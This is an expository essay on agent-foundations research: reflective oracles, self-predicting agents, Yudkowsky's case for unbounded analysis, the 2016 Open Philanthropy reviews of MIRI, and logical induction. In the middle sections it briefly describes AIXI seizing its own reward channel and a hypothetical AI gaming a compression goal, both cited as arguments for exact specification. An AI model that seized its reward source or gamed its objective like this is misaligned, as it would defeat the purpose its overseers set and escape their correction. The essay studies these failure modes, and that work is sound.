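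Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that adding a small random real number to each payoff in a game like Matching Pennies almost surely prevents players from learning to predict each other. Rational players randomise only when two actions are worth exactly the same, and random changes almost always break such ties. This does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' set of games, which is countable and so does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle is also free in how it answers about programs that never halt, and its answers affect the players' beliefs, which can make two actions tie exactly.

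They say they use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for a problem in game theory, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of hypercomputers. But they admit it is hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that this assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

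In all these results, an agent's beliefs about the world are separate from its beliefs about itself. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation by having agents consider whole "universes", which are programs that produce both the agent's actions and everything it observes. An agent therefore also predicts its own behaviour, and its choice can be evidence about similar agents.

When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect, since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice can reason that if it cooperates, its copy will too.

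Meulemans and colleagues prove that in a repeated game with visible moves, their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are close to the true probabilities of what happens. The result assumes a grain of truth and that each agent gives nonzero probability to every possible history. Otherwise, an agent could not work out what to infer from taking an action it never expected to take.

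The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. In one example, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this a prior probability α. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would defect forever against an opponent who does the same. If α > m/(1 + m), the agents may defect for a while but eventually cooperate forever. Otherwise, they defect forever. With m = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, so agents with α = 0.10 end up cooperating, while agents with α = 0.05 never do. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

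To get the grain of truth for a large class of universes, they use reflective oracles and a new oracle of their own. The new oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" about a single predictor. This predictor is a version of Solomonoff induction that weighs programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists. Like Solomonoff induction, and unlike a reflective oracle, it leaves out the missing probability of programs that stop producing output. But all agents that use it must start from the same prior, and the agents can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future.

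Agents with the new oracle still converge to a kind of subjective equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is not always enough, because for any such number there is a computable environment and a choice of universal machine for which the agent never converges to its best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. This result disproved a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier version of AIXI that predicts its own actions.

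A subjective equilibrium can also be bad. An agent might believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never try anything else, so it would never discover that the belief is false.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* describes a more basic limitation of reflective oracles, which is that the agents still need unlimited processing power and are assumed to know every consequence of their beliefs. A real agent has to act before it has worked most of these out. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues have the same limitation, and no computer could run them. Any practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and nobody yet knows how much worse its predictions would be. The agents also have to share an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a form of "precomputed consistency" and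 hope to replace it with something that agents could reach on their own.

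## Whether reasoning about impossible computers is sound and useful

All the agents described so far would need computers that nobody can build. Yudkowsky uses the term "unbounded analysis" for working out what a program would do if computing power were no constraint. A program that solves a problem under this assumption is an unbounded solution, and one that solves it on a real computer is a bounded solution. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, used the method for years. Critics have asked whether it leads to contradictions and whether its results are useful for real AI systems.

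### The case for unbounded analysis

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises:

1. If nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less.
2. Someone who cannot state even an unbounded solution is confused about the task.
3. This confusion is often easiest to attack in the simplest setting that still contains it.
4. An exact specification has definite consequences, so its author cannot answer a criticism with "I didn't mean that".

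His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He rightly concluded that there must be a person inside it, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position does not determine the next one because the opponent is free to choose. So Poe thought chess had nothing in common with the work of Charles Babbage's calculating machines.

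Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, which lets a machine work through every possible reply instead of having to know which move the opponent will make. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that searches to the end of every possible game and so plays perfectly. Since no computer could finish that search, he then described a shorter one that stops partway and judges each position by, for example, counting the pieces.

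By the time Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, programmers had added several new ideas. One was alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip the remaining replies to a move once it has found a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined.

In *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk, Yudkowsky puts most alignment problems at Poe's stage. He says that even with a hypercomputer, "you still couldn't write the Python program" that would be a nice AI.

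In a 2015 account of MIRI's approach, Nate Soares, then its executive director, described a computer the size of Jupiter whose only task would be to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method does not help, because its hypotheses are programs that predict percepts and rewards, and AIXI does not examine how those programs work. To count diamonds, an agent needs a model of the world in which it can find the carbon atoms. It also has to keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to program such an agent on a computer of any size.

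### Which premises carry the weight

The premise about computing power is nearly trivial, because a program that solves a problem with limited computing power would also solve it with unlimited computing power.

The premise about confusion needs qualifying. No ordinary computer of any size can solve the halting problem, but nobody is confused about what the problem is. People can also build a working system by trial and error without understanding why it works. Soares accepts this and thinks researchers could have made quite a lot of progress on neural networks without probability theory.

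He worries that tests miss whatever the designers did not think of. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested designs on a simulated board without radio waves, they would not have foreseen this.

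The argument depends most on the premise about simple settings, which assumes that what people learn there will carry over to real systems. It did in chess, where practical programs still search a tree of moves. Soares adds the examples of Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its foundations. But these are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. Yudkowsky also grants that building things can clear up confusion. For example, Poe might have thought of search if he had tried to build a machine that could tell legal moves from illegal ones.

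AIXI is the standard example of why an exact specification is useful. It maximises a reward signal that it receives from outside. If it can take control of the signal's source and predicts more reward from doing so, it will. Hutter had specified the whole agent, so nobody could object that it would understand what the reward was for.

Yudkowsky's talk has a shorter example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI's goal should be to compress the data it observes more and more, as science does. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do better by building a device that prints encrypted text, which looks random, and then reveals the key, making a huge amount of data compressible at once.

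Every working program is exact, so exactness does not require unlimited computing power. Exactness supports reasoning about hypercomputers only when combined with the premise that simple settings help, because a program written for a real computer has so many extra details that people can't easily tell which ones matter.

### Whether the assumption leads to contradictions

In 2015, LessWrong users argued about the method in the comments on Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI.) The commenter jessicat described MIRI's aim as finding ways to build a friendly AI with a hypercomputer, then replacing the hypercomputer with abilities that real AI systems might have. A critic called this "a very bad idea", arguing that anything follows from a contradiction and that people who start from a hypercomputer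 will "mostly derive paradox theorems and contradictions".

jessicat replied by restricting the method: "the unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded algorithms". Solomonoff induction qualifies, and so does finding a proof of a statement if one exists. In such cases, a large enough ordinary computer can get as close as anyone likes. Another commenter added that even if physics rules out hypercomputers, it does not follow that they are contradictory.

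That commenter was right, since the halting proof does not refute a level-1 oracle. The critic's better point was that results that start from one oracle often end up needing a stronger one. AIXI has this problem, since it is too hard to compute to appear among its own hypotheses. Reflective oracles avoid it, but only by giving random answers to some questions.

jessicat's restriction excludes some of the standard examples. Exact AIXI fails it under the original definition with an infinite future. Under the repaired definition, the version that accepts any action within ε of the best passes. So if a conclusion depends on how AIXI breaks an exact tie, it may say nothing about large finite computers. The conclusion that AIXI would seize its reward channel is safer, as long as doing so is worth more than ε.

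The restriction also guarantees less than it seems to, because nobody can tell at any given time how good an approximation to a limit-computable quantity is.

The critic then proposed starting instead with limited computing power and taking the limit only at the end. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had warned that paradoxes often come from taking a limit too early. For example, in a lottery with n tickets, each wins with probability 1/n, and the probabilities add up to 1 however large n is. But if we take the limit for each ticket before adding, every probability becomes 0, and so does the total. The critic added that models with limited resources explain facts about real minds that count as mere irrationality in unbounded models.

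jessicat agreed that bounded algorithms can be a source of ideas, even for unbounded problems. But nobody knew how an AI could work out its operator's values from the operator's behaviour, even with a black box that solved every induction problem. It would be silly, jessicat thought, to add the requirement that the induction problems be easy. This is a good answer for problems where computing power isn't the obstacle. It doesn't help where limited computing power is itself the subject, as when an agent has to decide how far to trust a calculation it cannot finish.

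### Two pitfalls

Yudkowsky admits that errors are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody can run the code. He describes two ways an unbounded solution can be empty.

Assuming unlimited computing power can simplify away the hard part of a problem. Suppose an agent wants to replace itself with a better version that has the same goals, and needs to know that the new version is safe. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate everything its successor would ever do and check the results. Yudkowsky's example in the Stanford talk is a noughts-and-crosses program that checks its successor's response to every possible move.

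He calls this cheating. To simulate its successor completely, the first agent has to be larger than the successor, so it can never use this method to approve a more capable one. Someone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program. But people can predict that the program will win without knowing how. An agent needs the same sort of general confidence in a successor smarter than itself.

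Yudkowsky turns the complaint into a new requirement that the agent must approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. He and his colleagues then tried agents that trust a successor on the basis of proofs, but were obstructed by Gödel's theorem. ZF can prove that PA proves only truths, but it cannot prove this about itself. An agent that demands such a proof can therefore trust only successors with weaker proof systems than its own, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky accepts that this obstacle might be limited to agents that rely on proofs, and says that anyone who thinks probabilities solve the problem can now be asked to show how.

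The other pitfall is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. AIXI's program is outside its environment, so AIXI cannot consider that it might drop an anvil on its own head. Someone might claim to fix this by adding a term to AIXI's formula that stands for "the expected value of everything that changes or damages the agent". But unless they say how to calculate that term, nobody could write the program, even for an infinitely fast computer.

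Yudkowsky suggests that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign for both. Whether a paper was too easy is a matter of judgement, so it is easier to dispute than a program's failure when somebody runs it.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, tried to evaluate MIRI's research. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth was about systems that reason about their own reasoning. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on the research agenda.

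In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser objected that problems that come from Gödel's theorem would hardly matter for real AI systems. The adviser expected these systems to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but do not work by proving theorems. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. He noted that the trick behind the halting proof isn't specific to systems based on logic.

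The two sides partly agreed. Soares accepted another adviser's point that systems reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the problem, since humans more or less manage to trust themselves. He still wanted to know why some self-reference works and some fails.

Another objection was that MIRI's theorems describe what happens in the limit. A system can meet such a guarantee and still be certain of something false now, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. That is a reason for MIRI to work on something else, but it doesn't show what a guarantee about the limit tells us about a system with a fixed amount of computing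 time.

A third reviewer complained that an algorithm that goes through all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI was "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards", not looking for practical algorithms. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so from that starting point even a doubly exponential algorithm is progress.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It likened the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor would produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's potential tentative. It had considered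 giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

The reviewers' reaction did not surprise Soares, who had predicted only a 20% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers on logical uncertainty good, and an 8% chance for another. He considered neither paper very interesting on its own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to another of the five results, still unpublished at the time of the reviews.

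### Logical induction

That result is the best example of working inwards. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them every day as it proves more theorems.

The program treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. The traders are all the betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. The program must set prices so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

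For digits of π too far along for any fast program to predict, about one in ten claims of the form "this digit is a 5" is true. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at a profit, taking in 30 cents per share and paying out 10 cents on average. To prevent this, the price has to move towards 10 cents.

Each day the program considers finitely many traders with limited budgets, and looks for prices at which their combined bets can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. With one claim, it is easy to see that such a price exists, provided that the traders' orders change smoothly with the price:

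- If they still want to buy at $1, the price is $1, and buyers cannot gain.
- If they still want to sell at $0, the price is $0, and sellers cannot gain.
- Otherwise, at some price in between, their orders cancel out.

A fixed-point theorem extends this to many claims at once, and the program finds suitable prices by searching. The program can also handle claims about its own prices. If a claim is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents, the price ends up close to 50 cents. A reflective oracle handles the same kind of paradox by answering at random.

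An ordinary Turing machine can run all this, and each day's prices take a finite time to compute. This is close to what the critic on LessWrong had asked for, since the program always has finite resources and its beliefs improve as it gets more. But the guarantees still concern the limit, with no bound on how many days the prices take to become good, and the program is far too slow for practical use.

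Logical induction changed Open Philanthropy's decision more than its general opinion. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed the result very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

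Dewey estimated the same year that a mature version of this research had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He thought probability theory was a fairer comparison, because researchers use it all the time even though hardly anyone tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

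### What has happened since

MIRI says it turned to Agent Foundations, the research programme behind these papers, in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on different, engineering-heavy alignment research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope that such work would produce significant results soon enough. In the discussion afterwards, one commenter asked why an organisation that wants to halt AI development would not fund the research that a halt would make time for. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that the team's work was worthwhile, but that the leadership did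 not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) shows that the organisation was publishing daily commentary on AI news by mid-2026.

Soares and Yudkowsky's reason is about time and doesn't affect the four premises, but it makes the chess example look less encouraging. If going from an unbounded solution to a bounded one takes anything like 47 years, even a correct solution on paper could come too late.

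One original reason for avoiding running code has also weakened. Yudkowsky wrote that current AI algorithms were often a poor fit for demonstrating the problems he expected in advanced AI. A later note on the Arbital page says that "current" refers to a decade before the note, and that nobody can still make the claim with confidence. Where a real system shows one of these problems, researchers can now study it directly.

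People who study ideal agents still use unbounded analysis. In 2025, Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. both published new theorems about uncomputable agents. Both groups also try to move from uncomputable agents closer to computable ones. Wyeth et al. prove that some of their strategies are limit-computable, and Meulemans et al. look for something that could replace the shared oracle.
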